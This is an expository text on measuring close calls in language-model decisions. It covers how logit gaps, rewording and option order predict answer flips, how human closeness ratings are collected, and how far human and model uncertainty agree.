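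The published rewrites in Hu and colleagues' study changed the questions more than spelling errors do. The researchers took MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly and gave it six rewritten versions of each. Qwen3-32B failed on about 8% of the rewrites, and Gemma 4 31B failed on about 7%. The gap on the original wording, measured as the right answer's lead over the next-highest answer, predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.869 for Qwen and 0.787 for Gemma.

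Hu and colleagues then added two measurements based on activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. They measured how far a rewrite shifted the activations at one layer and how much that shift had grown or shrunk at a later layer. Together with the gap, these measurements raised the AUROC to 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma. The Qwen test used questions and types of rewrite held out of the fitting, although the researchers had used the same data to help choose the layers.

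The improvement has limited practical value, because taking the internal measurements requires running the rewritten prompt, which also produces the new answer. The measurements are more useful for explaining flips than for predicting them, and they do not always help. On a new set of logic questions, the gap alone scored 0.956 for Qwen, while the combined score reached only 0.926. A version of the combined score that the researchers developed after seeing this result reached 0.978. All three figures are based on only 15 failures in 604 rewrites.

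Unlike the internal measurements, the original gap is the same for every rewrite of a question, so it can't show which rewrites will cause a flip. For 92 questions, Qwen failed on some rewrites but not others. When Hu and colleagues compared a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question, the internal measurements identified the failed one 81% of the time.

Whether a rewrite causes a flip can also depend on the order of the options. In a later experiment, the researchers gave Qwen rewritten logic questions with the options in four different orders. They used only questions that Qwen had answered correctly in all four orders before the rewrite. Of the 32 rewrites that made Qwen answer incorrectly in at least one order, 28 did so in only one order and none did so in all four.

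### Reordering

Swapping two options changes the gap from c + p to c − p, where c is the content margin and p the position effect from the earlier calculation. The answer flips whenever p is larger than c in absolute value. c and p cannot be separated from a single reading, so a wide gap can be less stable than a narrow one. Suppose p is 3 in favour of the first position. An applicant who stands first and leads by 5 has a content margin of 2, and loses by 1 after the swap. An applicant who stands second and leads by 0.5 has a content margin of 3.5, and leads by 6.5 after the swap.

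In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested whether a single reading can predict if a judge's verdict will flip when the answers are swapped. Four small language models judged 534 pairs of answers in both orders at temperature zero. For 100 of the pairs, they also repeated the comparison in the same order. No verdict changed when the order stayed the same, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 of each judge's 100 verdicts.

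| Judge | Verdicts changed by a repeat (of 100) | Verdicts changed by a swap (of 100) | AUROC of the logit gap | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0 | 47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 19 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 30 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 43 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The gap was a weak predictor, and for Llama it was almost useless. The researchers' predictor used the gap's direction as well as its size, so it could partly account for a general preference for one position. The low scores therefore suggest that the position effect varied from pair to pair. The gap may also have been less informative because the judges wrote brief reasoning and a confidence rating before the verdict.

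The last column shows the results of a probe, a simple classifier that Shaik and colleagues trained to predict whether a swap would change the verdict. Its input was the model's activations just before the verdict in the first order. The probe did better than the gap for all four judges, and it scored between 0.69 and 0.85 on a different set of comparisons without retraining. The activations therefore contain information about order flips that the gap does not.

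A probe is still an awkward way to predict whether a model's choice will flip when the options are swapped. It requires access to the model's activations and a few hundred pairs that the model has already judged in both orders. Running the model once more on each pair, with the options swapped, shows whether the choice flips.

The gap predicts flips better when models answer directly. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open models on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions and took the most likely letter as the answer, without reasoning. They rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position, and counted a question as flipping if the model ever chose a different option. The difference in probability between the two leading options in the original order predicted flips with a median AUROC of 0.85. Exam questions probably also include more clear-cut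 decisions than pairs of long answers do, which would raise the AUROC.

Ok and colleagues also prove how flips relate to a preference for certain letters. If a model always chooses the same option, a full rotation puts that option under every letter once, so the question adds equally to all the letter counts. Only questions that flip can make the counts uneven. The overall unevenness, measured as a standard deviation, therefore equals the share of questions that flip multiplied by the unevenness among those questions. If 10% of questions flip, a slight overall preference for the letter A is ten times as strong among the questions that flip.

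The two usual remedies affect different parts of this product. Dividing out a model's general preference for each letter makes the flipping answers less skewed toward particular letters, but removes almost none of the flips. Multiplying each option's probabilities from one order and its reverse (equivalently, adding their logarithms) stops about a third of the flipping questions from flipping, though some of these then get a wrong answer in both orders.

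Order flips are rarer in newer judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They measured how many verdicts changed when two answers were swapped, then subtracted how many changed when the same comparison was repeated. The difference was at most 6% of verdicts for the 2026 models, compared with more than 20% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. It was up to 24% for decision models, which write no text.

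### Random noise and systematic pushes

The difference between these disturbances becomes clearer if the formula includes a systematic push, b, which is positive when it favours the option in the lead:

P(flip) = Φ(−(|m| + b)/σ).

With b = 0, the chance of a flip depends only on the gap and the noise scale, and decisions with the smallest gaps flip most often. Suppose instead that σ is 0.5 and the disturbance pushes every decision by 3 towards the first option. If the second option leads by 2, the answer flips 98% of the time, compared with 0.003% without the push. If the first option leads by only 0.25, the answer practically never flips. Ranking these two decisions by gap size would wrongly predict that the one with the 0.25 gap is more likely to flip.

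Compression that leaves a model's accuracy intact mostly behaves like the case with b = 0, since it narrows gaps about as often as it widens them. Position effects are pushes, as are cues that make one answer look better or worse. Lukassen and colleagues added such cues, for example a claim that most people prefer one answer, to comparisons by eight decision models. In most of their tests, the cues mainly affected close calls. They flipped 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 (a gap of less than 0.4) and 3% of those with a probability above 0.9 (a gap of more than 2.2).

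Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone or adding an invented citation to it also flipped confident verdicts. The emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of these flips may have been reasonable. The two answers in the tone test differed mainly in clarity, and the emotional version may have been less clear. A judge may also have good reason to mark down an answer with an implausible citation.

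A tester can look for a push in the data used to estimate σ. If all the gaps use the same sign convention, for example positive when the first option or the option with the cue leads, the mean change in the gap estimates the push. If the mean change is small compared with σ, the gap is probably a fair guide to which decisions will flip. However, pushes that differ from item to item can still average to nearly zero, as they seem to have done in Shaik and colleagues' judges, so it is worth applying the disturbance to a sample and calculating the AUROC before relying on the gap for the rest.

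## Collecting human ratings of closeness

Logit gaps and flip rates measure how close a decision is for the model. They don't show whether two applicants are evenly matched, so testers who need to know that usually ask people. Besides closeness ratings and vote splits, testers can collect graded preferences, where raters pick the better applicant and say whether the difference is slight or large. Testers can also record how long each rater takes to choose or ask how confident the rater is. These measures can give very different results for the same pair.

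### Asking the question directly

Jury researchers have long been interested in close cases, for much the same reason as people who test models. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel suggested in the 1960s that close evidence frees jurors to act on values that have no place in the law (Farrell and Givelber, *Liberation Reconsidered*, 2010). To test this idea, researchers need someone to judge which cases are close.

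*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) analysed questionnaires from 382 felony trials in four US courts. Judges, jurors, prosecutors and defence lawyers assessed the same cases, often on seven-point scales, and judges also said how they would have decided. When the evidence was middling, judges leaned more towards conviction than juries did, whether the judges or the jurors rated the evidence. But in cases that the judge considered weak, judges were more likely than juries to acquit. This second result is partly to be expected, because a judge who finds the evidence weak will favour acquittal. It is therefore safer to take closeness ratings from people whose choices are not being compared.

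For the two applicants, the question could read:

*Consider only the requirements in the job description. How evenly matched are these two applicants?*

| Rating | Label |
|---|---|
| 1 | One is much better |
| 3 | One is clearly better |
| 5 | One is slightly better |
| 7 | Evenly matched |

Raters can use the numbers in between, and a separate box is labelled "I can't judge this from the information given". The first sentence matters because raters who apply different criteria are answering different questions. Raters are not asked how difficult the choice was, because a long calculation is difficult even when only one answer is possible.

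The separate box matters because a rater who has no idea might otherwise choose a rating near "evenly matched". In *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, Lee and Coricelli (2020) asked people how much they would like to eat various snacks and how sure they were of each rating. Very high and very low ratings almost always came with high certainty. Ratings in the middle sometimes came from people who were unsure and sometimes from people who were quite certain the snack was average.

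A follow-up question ("How sure are you about that?") separates the two. *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making* (Lee and Daunizeau, 2021) used a more precise method, in which people widened a bar around their rating until it covered every value that seemed plausible to them.

Raters may refuse to make a moral choice for several reasons. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of decisions about which patient should receive a transplant, notes that indecision may reflect conflicting values, reluctance to decide another person's fate, or options that are hard to tell apart. A short list of reasons next to the box would let raters indicate which applies.

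### Rate first, then choose

If the same people rate closeness and make the choices, they should rate first. In Lee and Coricelli's second experiment, people rated snacks, chose between pairs of them and then rated them all again. After the choice, the two ratings in a pair tended to move apart. For example, someone might rate two snacks 60 and 58, choose the first, and then rate them 64 and 55, widening the difference from 2 to 9. The shift was largest for pairs that had started close together, which are the pairs a closeness rating should pick out.

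Lee and Daunizeau attribute the shift to thinking harder about the options during a difficult choice. Random error in the first ratings could also produce part of it without any change of mind. The choice gives extra information about what the person really likes, so the second ratings will on average move toward the choice. The true effect may therefore be smaller than it looks, but asking for the rating first takes no extra work.

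Choosing can also affect what people look at afterwards. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports experiments in which people spent longer looking at the option they had first chosen, especially if they were confident. A rater who chooses an applicant and then rereads both applications may also spend longer on the chosen applicant's.

Using separate groups of raters for closeness ratings and choices costs more, but it is the cleanest design because neither answer can influence the other. Raters can only report their confidence in a choice after making it, which is one reason to treat confidence as a separate measure.

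### Slightly better, better, much better

Graded preferences are common in the data that companies use to train reward models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had three to five people compare each pair of answers in HelpSteer2, a public dataset from Nvidia. Each rater picked the better answer and one of three strengths of preference, or said that neither answer was valid.

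| Level | When raters should use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | The difference is minor or a matter of taste, and the answers are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well |
| Better | One answer is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate |
| Much better | For example, only one answer is correct, or only one follows all the instructions |

These levels depend on the type of flaw as well as on how torn the rater feels. Under the instructions, raters had to call a correct answer "much better" than one that was wrong but otherwise excellent. They also had to prefer the shorter answer if everything else was equal. That is a sensible way to break ties in training data, but it would ruin a test of whether people prefer short answers in close calls.

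Wang and colleagues did not let raters declare a tie, because they wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make people look closely at small differences. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), in which experts judged aesthetic quality, offers some support for this. Individual experts called between 0 and 26% of their comparisons ties, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. But forced choice makes closeness harder to measure, because "slightly better" then covers both a small preference and none at all.

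Comparing two answers side by side picks up differences that separate scores miss. The same raters also scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. When two answers had equal scores, the raters still had a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Subtracting one score from the other would therefore make too many pairs look tied.

The published version of the data is a poor source of close calls. For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. They removed the 10% of pairs where even these three ratings differed by more than two points, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement between raters rose from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Removing unclear cases makes sense for training a reward model, but a tester looking for close calls needs the raw ratings.

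### Why a split vote doesn't mean a close call

Suppose four people compare two answers on this scale, with negative numbers for the first answer and positive numbers for the second.

| Ratings | Votes | Average | Average strength, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | 2–2 | 0 | 1 |
| −3, −3, 3, 3 | 2–2 | 0 | 3 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1 | 4–0 | −1 | 1 |
| −3, −3, −3, −3 | 4–0 | −3 | 3 |

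In the first row, everyone finds the answers nearly equal, while in the second, two camps favor opposite answers and each finds the choice obvious. The votes and the average are the same in both rows, so only the average strength distinguishes them. In the third row, all four raters choose the same answer, but each considers it a close call.

The case in the second row is common in real data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied individual ratings from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each. It called a pair diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who considered it significantly better than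 the other.

The researchers then examined examples by hand to find why raters disagreed. A pair could have more than one cause. The most common was length, which was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref examples and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers had 356 and 53 words. A person who wants a full discussion and one who wants a quick reply can prefer different answers and both be quite sure. Raters also disagreed because the prompt was ambiguous, or because one answer refused a request that the other fulfilled. Missed errors contributed to disagreement in only 14% and 24% of the examples, respectively.

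These figures don't measure the share of all split votes that come from opposing camps, because the definition leaves out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, and some of those are close calls. The study does show that a tester can't assume a split vote means a close call.

Stated confidence doesn't always fall when people disagree. The annotators in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) scored how subjective texts were and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. The correlation between their total confidence and the size of their disagreement was only −0.09, which was not statistically significant. *Why Do Juries Hang* describes a similar pattern in court, where members of deadlocked juries disagreed much more about the strength of the prosecution's case than members of juries that reached a verdict.

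*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured how opinion split and how certain each side was on 135 personal dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where users vote on who is at fault in a conflict. The data contained 54,827 verdicts, and a language model classified how certain each accompanying comment sounded. When the minority was smaller than about 30%, the majority was usually more certain. When the split was nearly even, either side could be more certain. People with strong opinions are probably overrepresented because commenting is voluntary.

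### Recovering strength from indirect signals

Most preference data contain only choices, so researchers have looked for other signs of how strong each preference was. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested three on the MultiPref dataset: agreement among the four raters, the stated strength of each preference ("slight" or "clear") and response time. The method ranks comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains a reward model to give larger score differences to the stronger ones. For stated strength and response time, it ranks each person's comparisons separately because raters differ. For example, a 40-second choice may be slow for one rater and fast for another.

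The researchers then tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate set of comparisons. The model trained with agreement scored 3.0 percentage points higher than one trained on the choices alone, and it needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the standard method. Stated strength added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. It had only two levels, and the method gets no training signal from comparing two preferences at the same level. Response time did not help. The recorded times included much more than the decision itself, because the raters in MultiPref also had to explain their choices and fill in other fields.

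Agreement between raters can be an excellent signal for training a reward model without being the best measure of closeness. A reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, so the best score difference is about zero both when raters are indifferent and when half strongly prefer one answer and half the other. Agreement also mixes these two cases, but a closeness rating has to separate them.

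### How fast, how sure and how consistent

The drift-diffusion model, a common model of response time, treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence that ends when the total reaches one of two boundaries. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version in which the evidence drifts at speed v, equal to the difference in value between the options, and the boundaries are at −½ and ½. The chance of choosing the better option is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), the same curve that converts a logit gap into a probability, and the average decision time is tanh(v/2)/(2v).

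| Difference in value | Better option chosen | Average time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 48% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% |

Between a difference of 0 and a difference of 1, the choices change a lot and the time hardly changes. Between 4 and 8, the time changes a lot and the choices hardly change. If the model is right, response time is therefore better for ranking clear decisions, and choices are better for telling a tie from a slight preference. The two can also be combined, since the difference between the two vote shares divided by the average time equals 2v. But this assumes that everyone in the group agrees on how much each option is worth, and that all the time is spent deciding. The second assumption fails for two long job applications, where people spend most of the time reading.

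Experiments with food offer the most detailed evidence on how these measures relate in people. Lee and Hare (2023), in *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, had 107 people rate 100 snacks on a slider from "Hate it!" to "Love it!" and then choose between 50 pairs. In 77% of the choices, people picked the snack they had rated higher. The researchers had paired snacks that people in an earlier study rated similarly, so the figure would probably be higher for random pairs. When the snacks differed more in value, choices were generally more consistent, faster and more confident.

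Consistency also depends on how uncertain people are about the values. Brus, Aebersold and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, had 33 people rate foods twice, without warning them about the second round. Choices were less consistent with the ratings when the two ratings of a food differed more, even after the researchers accounted for the difference in value.

The evidence is weaker when people report their own uncertainty. In Lee and Coricelli's data, people's choices followed their ratings more closely when they felt sure about the foods, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets*, which gave people three options at a time, found no significant link between certainty and consistency. Having people rate the same items twice therefore seems a better test of uncertainty than asking people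 how sure they are.

Confidence is also a biased measure of closeness. In the study by Brus and colleagues, people were more confident when both foods were attractive, but their choices were no more consistent. The total value of the two foods was related to confidence more than five times as strongly as the difference between them. Raters may also feel confident about choosing between two excellent applicants, even if they would choose the other one next week. Variation in a person's ratings predicted inconsistent choices but had no reliable effect on confidence.

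Response time is also an inconsistent sign of certainty. Lee and Coricelli asked for three rounds of ratings. In the first round, people answered slightly faster when they felt certain (a correlation of −0.10), but the link disappeared in the second round and reversed in the third. Response time and confidence are useful as additional evidence, but neither should replace a direct question about closeness.

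### Who should rate, and how many people it takes

The choice of raters depends on whose sense of closeness matters. Recruiters are well placed to rate job applications, and ordinary users to rate the tone of a chatbot's reply. If raters are likely to split into opposing camps, the tester should include people from each. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) had 30 people rate each policy, with equal numbers of Republicans, Independents and Democrats. The researchers replaced the 7% who failed an attention check. A tester with such a panel can first calculate closeness within each group. If every group has a clear preference but the groups disagree with each other, the pair is not a close call.

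To work out how many raters each item needs, the tester can start with a pilot. If the scores of any two raters correlate at r on average, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of that size. With r = 0.3, five raters give a reliability of 0.68, ten give 0.81 and twenty give 0.90. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people scored how well captions fitted images. Their scores correlated at only about 0.65 with each other, but their average correlated at 0.93 with the reference scores.

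A vote split takes more raters than an average of closeness ratings, because each vote contains little information. If ten people split 5–5, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 19% to 81%. If thirty people split 15–15, it still runs from 31% to 69%. By comparison, the average of ten closeness ratings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points has a standard error of about half a point on the seven-point scale.

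These calculations treat raters as interchangeable, but people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of scores at either end of a five-point scale ranged from 10% for one rater to 81% for another. If each item goes to different raters, some items will look closer only because cautious people rated them. To reduce this effect, the tester can give every rater the same items or convert each person's scores to ranks before averaging. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), which covers human ratings used to compare models, accounting for rater habits raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 in one dataset and from 40 to 100 in another.

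A few extra items help check reliability. Showing some pairs twice, far apart and without telling the raters, measures how consistent each rater is. Raters should give a rating close to 7 to a pair of nearly identical applicants, and close to 1 to a pair in which one applicant is clearly unqualified.

### What raters should and shouldn't see

Raters should not see the model's answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave some of its 410 annotators labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions pulled their labels towards the model's and made the annotators more confident, but no faster. In a closeness study, these effects would make close calls look clearer and exaggerate how much people agree with the model.

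Seeing other people's votes has a similar influence. Chen and colleagues had 2,159 people judge two dilemmas each, and then judge them again after seeing how Reddit users had voted, how certain each side was, both or neither. Without this information, people changed sides or became less confident in 5.3% of judgments. When they saw only the vote split, they did so in 15.9%. Raters should therefore work alone and see no running totals.

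Finally, the raters and the model need the same information. Eisenberg and colleagues note that Kalven and Zeisel found judges and juries sometimes disagreed because the judge knew facts that the jury did not. The HelpSteer2 instructions told raters to search the internet when they were unsure whether an answer was correct. A choice may be obvious to a rater who looks up the facts, while a model without a search tool has to decide from the text alone. The simplest solution is to show raters the exact prompt, including any instructions about how to choose, and to ban outside searches unless the model can search too.

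The order of the options should vary between raters, because people can also favour an option for its position. In HelpSteer2, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the second answers were better on average or whether raters favoured what they had read last. Showing each pair in one order to half the raters and in the reverse order to the other half would have settled the question.

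## How far people and models agree on which decisions are close

People and models agree only partly on which decisions are close. Models tend to be less certain on items that divide people, but the link is usually weak and differs a lot between models. None of the studies compared here had people rate how evenly balanced the options were. Most use vote splits, but a split vote can mean either that people found the decision close or that they confidently disagreed. Three studies come nearer to a direct rating: one recorded how confident annotators said they were, one timed experts as they decided, and one let people flip a coin instead of choosing.

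| Material | Measure for people | Measure for models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion polls | Spread of survey answers | Entropy from logits | Above 0.5 |
| Statements about captions | Label split and confidence | Entropy from logits | 0.235 (median) |
| Statements about photos | Label split and confidence | Entropy from logits | 0.147 (median) |
| Emotions in comments | Label split | Entropy over repeated runs | 0.20 to 0.24 |
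| Scoring of maths explanations | Time taken | Stated confidence | −0.18 to −0.43 |

The last row is negative because models were less confident when people took longer, which is the expected direction.

### Opinion polls and the number of options

The highest correlations come from a study of small, older models, *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025) put 2,998 questions from US surveys to ten Llama 3 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated the entropy of the survey answers and the entropy of the model's probabilities for the answer letters. The correlation between the two was above 0.5 for every model.

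The models' uncertainty seemed to follow human disagreement even when their answers differed from people's. Their top answer matched the most popular human answer on only 27–43% of questions, and their ranking of the options was essentially unrelated to the human ranking.

Part of this result could come from the number of options, which averaged 3.77 but varied between questions. More options raise the maximum entropy of both the people's answers and the model's, from 1 bit with two options to 2.3 bits with five. Suppose half the questions in a set have two options and half have five. In both groups, the people's entropy and the model's each average 70% of the maximum, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the two percentages are unrelated. The correlation between the entropies is then zero within each group but 0.63 across the whole set.

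Moore and colleagues don't describe any correction for the number of options, so the correlation among questions with the same number of options could be well below 0.5. A tester can avoid this problem by dividing each entropy by its maximum possible value, or by using only questions with two options.

The match rate has a similar flaw. The paper compares it with a chance level of 26.5%, which is one divided by the average number of options. Random guessing matches more often than that when some questions have more options than others. In the made-up set, guessing matches the top answer on half of the two-option questions and a fifth of the five-option questions, or 35% overall. The paper's method would give 29%, which is one divided by the average of 3.5 options. Some of the weaker models may therefore have matched people no more often than chance.

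Polls have two advantages for this comparison. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Watson and colleagues, 2025) uses opinion questions because they have no correct answer, so people and models can't differ just because one knows facts the other doesn't. Each of the 38 questions also had at least 5,079 human responses, enough to estimate the vote split very precisely. But 38 questions are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.71.

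### Weaker links with captions, photos and emotions

When the number of options is fixed, the correlations are much lower. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) uses an entailment task, in which people decide whether a text or image supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Five annotators judged each of 225 statements, first with the caption of a photo and later with the photo itself, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Thirteen vision-language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters judged the same statements, and the researchers calculated each model's entropy from the logits of the three answer letters.

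Across two measures of human uncertainty, disagreement between annotators and their lack of confidence, the median correlation with model entropy was 0.235 for captions and 0.147 for photos. With captions, annotators' average confidence was 5.4 when all five agreed and still 4.7 when they split three to two, so many of the split items were probably not close calls for the individual annotators.

Small panels also make the correlation look weaker than it is. If the splits from two panels of five correlated at 0.5, a true correlation of 0.33 with the model would appear as 0.33 × √0.5 = 0.23. The choice of items may have lowered the correlation further. All 225 statements came from a set that earlier annotators had marked as neither supported nor contradicted by the caption, and correlations tend to shrink when the items are alike.

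Models and people agreed only weakly on which Reddit comments were hard to label by emotion. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B label 2,000 comments with 27 emotions or "neutral". Each model labelled each comment ten times at each of four temperatures. The entropy of each model's labels correlated at 0.20 to 0.24 with the entropy of the labels from three to five human annotators.

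Noisy human labels can't explain all of the shortfall. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model trained on labels from the same collection, reached 0.47 on the same comments, although some of those comments may have been in its training data.

Entropy in this study measures more than changes in the answer between runs, because a reply could list several emotions. A comment that a model labels "joy" and "surprise" in every run has an entropy of 1 bit, even though the answer never changes. This may be why the correlation for GPT-5.4-mini was as high at temperature 0 (0.22) as at temperature 1 (0.21).

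### How high could the correlation be?

A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 between a model and people may not be much lower than the correlation between two measures of human difficulty. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) used 2,100 decisions about whether a student's explanation of a maths problem met a given criterion, each made by three experts. Whether the experts disagreed and how long they took correlated at only 0.32.

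Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made the same decisions and stated their confidence. All three were less confident when the experts had taken longer, with correlations of −0.43 for Claude, −0.27 for GPT and −0.18 for Gemini. Claude's confidence followed the experts' response times at least as closely as disagreement among the experts did. Its stated confidence averaged 91% when the experts were unanimous and 83% when they were split.

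Burleigh points out that the link doesn't necessarily mean the models and the experts found the same things ambiguous. For example, a long conversation takes more time to read and might also lower a model's confidence.

In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, a 2025 study of content moderation, people and models chose between pairs of posts containing slurs. The models mostly reasoned longest when the two slurs were about equally offensive. A model made the same choice as the human participant 51–63% of the time on the fifth of pairs where it reasoned most, compared with 75–95% on the fifth where it reasoned least. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because no model can match a randomly chosen person more than half the time on a pair that splits people evenly.

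### Repeated runs on political texts

Flips and human splits are simpler to compare on a yes/no task. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and asked whether each text fitted a category, such as speeches that present climate change as a security threat. The three researchers labelled every text independently, using the same written rules as the models. Seven open models then labelled each text ten times at temperature 1. The table shows how often a model changed its label at least once.

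| Model | Texts on which the three people agreed | Texts on which they split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

The difference was statistically significant only for GPT-OSS-20B, Llama and Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers, which gives its runs more chances to diverge.

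Even the best of these models would be a rough guide to human disagreement. The people's agreement rates imply that they split on about 28% of the texts. If a tester flagged every text on which GPT-OSS-20B changed its label, people would have split on roughly six in ten of the flagged texts, but the tester would miss about six in ten of all the texts people split on. With Qwen2.5-14B, about seven in ten flags would be correct, but the tester would miss 94% of the texts people split on.

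Changing the prompt revealed more than repeating it. Nakamura and colleagues made 64 versions of the prompt by including or omitting each of six parts, among them the definition of the category and the classification rules. In every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest of the seven, answers differed between versions significantly more often on texts that people had disagreed about.

Gemma 3 27B almost never changed its label across repeated runs. But in the seven studies with the more reliable human labels, removing a definition from the prompt changed its label for 16% of the texts that had divided people and 6% of the others. Removing a definition changes the model's instructions, so these are not strictly rewording flips. Still, the result suggests that a model can find roughly the same decisions close as people do, even when repeated runs don't reveal it.

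### Disagreement between models

A tester can also run several models once each and look for items where their answers differ. Nakamura and colleagues did this with 13 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Studies | Two models disagree, people agreed | Two models disagree, people split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with more reliable human labels | 8% | 27% |
| Seven with less reliable human labels | 9% | 26% |

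The researchers then recruited 165 crowd workers for an independent check. For each study, the workers labelled the ten texts on which the models had disagreed most and the ten on which they had disagreed least. A pair of workers was roughly 14 percentage points more likely to disagree on the texts with the most model disagreement than on the other texts.

Under the value-plus-noise model, this works because models differ in their leans, and a small difference in lean can make two models give different answers on a text near the boundary but not on a clear one. The method also works for models that never flip on their own. However, models with similar training may share a lean and so all give the same answer to a question that people find close. A weak model can cause the opposite problem by disagreeing with the rest on texts that are clear to everyone else, which is why Nakamura and colleagues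 advise leaving out models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other.

Image classifiers can agree on a label when people don't. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight models to recognise objects and eight to recognise facial expressions. The eight models for each task all gave the same label to 50.4% of the object photos and 33.5% of the faces, even though the human votes were divided.

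The figure for objects exaggerates the problem. About 51 people labelled each photo, and a single stray vote made the photo count as divided. If each person makes a careless mistake 1% of the time, 40% of unambiguous photos will have a divided vote. Correlations avoid this cut-off, but they were moderate at best. A single classifier's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.24 to 0.55, and comparing all eight classifiers raised the correlation only modestly.

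### Moral choices

An early survey, MoralChoice, suggested that language models are uncertain about the same moral questions as people. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 28 models about 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 without one, such as whether to help a dying parent end their life. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones.

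Some models, however, were uncertain even in clear scenarios, sometimes because their answers depended on the wording. Others had firm preferences in ambiguous scenarios, and the preferences of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two early versions of Claude largely agreed.

The survey's method is still useful for detecting uncertainty that comes from how a question is asked. It asked each question in six forms, using three wordings and two orders of the options, and calculated the entropy both within each form and across all six. Suppose a model always chooses one action in three of the forms and the other action in the remaining three. The entropy is zero within every form but 1 bit across all six, so the uncertainty comes entirely from the wording or the order of the options.

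Later models often give the same answer to a dilemma every time. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) put 144 dilemmas to four models, 100 times each at temperature 0.7. All 100 answers were the same in 52.4% of the 576 model-dilemma pairs. The share ranged from 33% for Mistral Large to 64% for GPT-4o, and was higher for dilemmas that set many people against few (70%) than for those that set young against old (40%). But the low temperature hides some close calls. If a model that answers directly gives 100 identical answers at 0.7, it could still give the other answer up to about 8% of the time at temperature 1.

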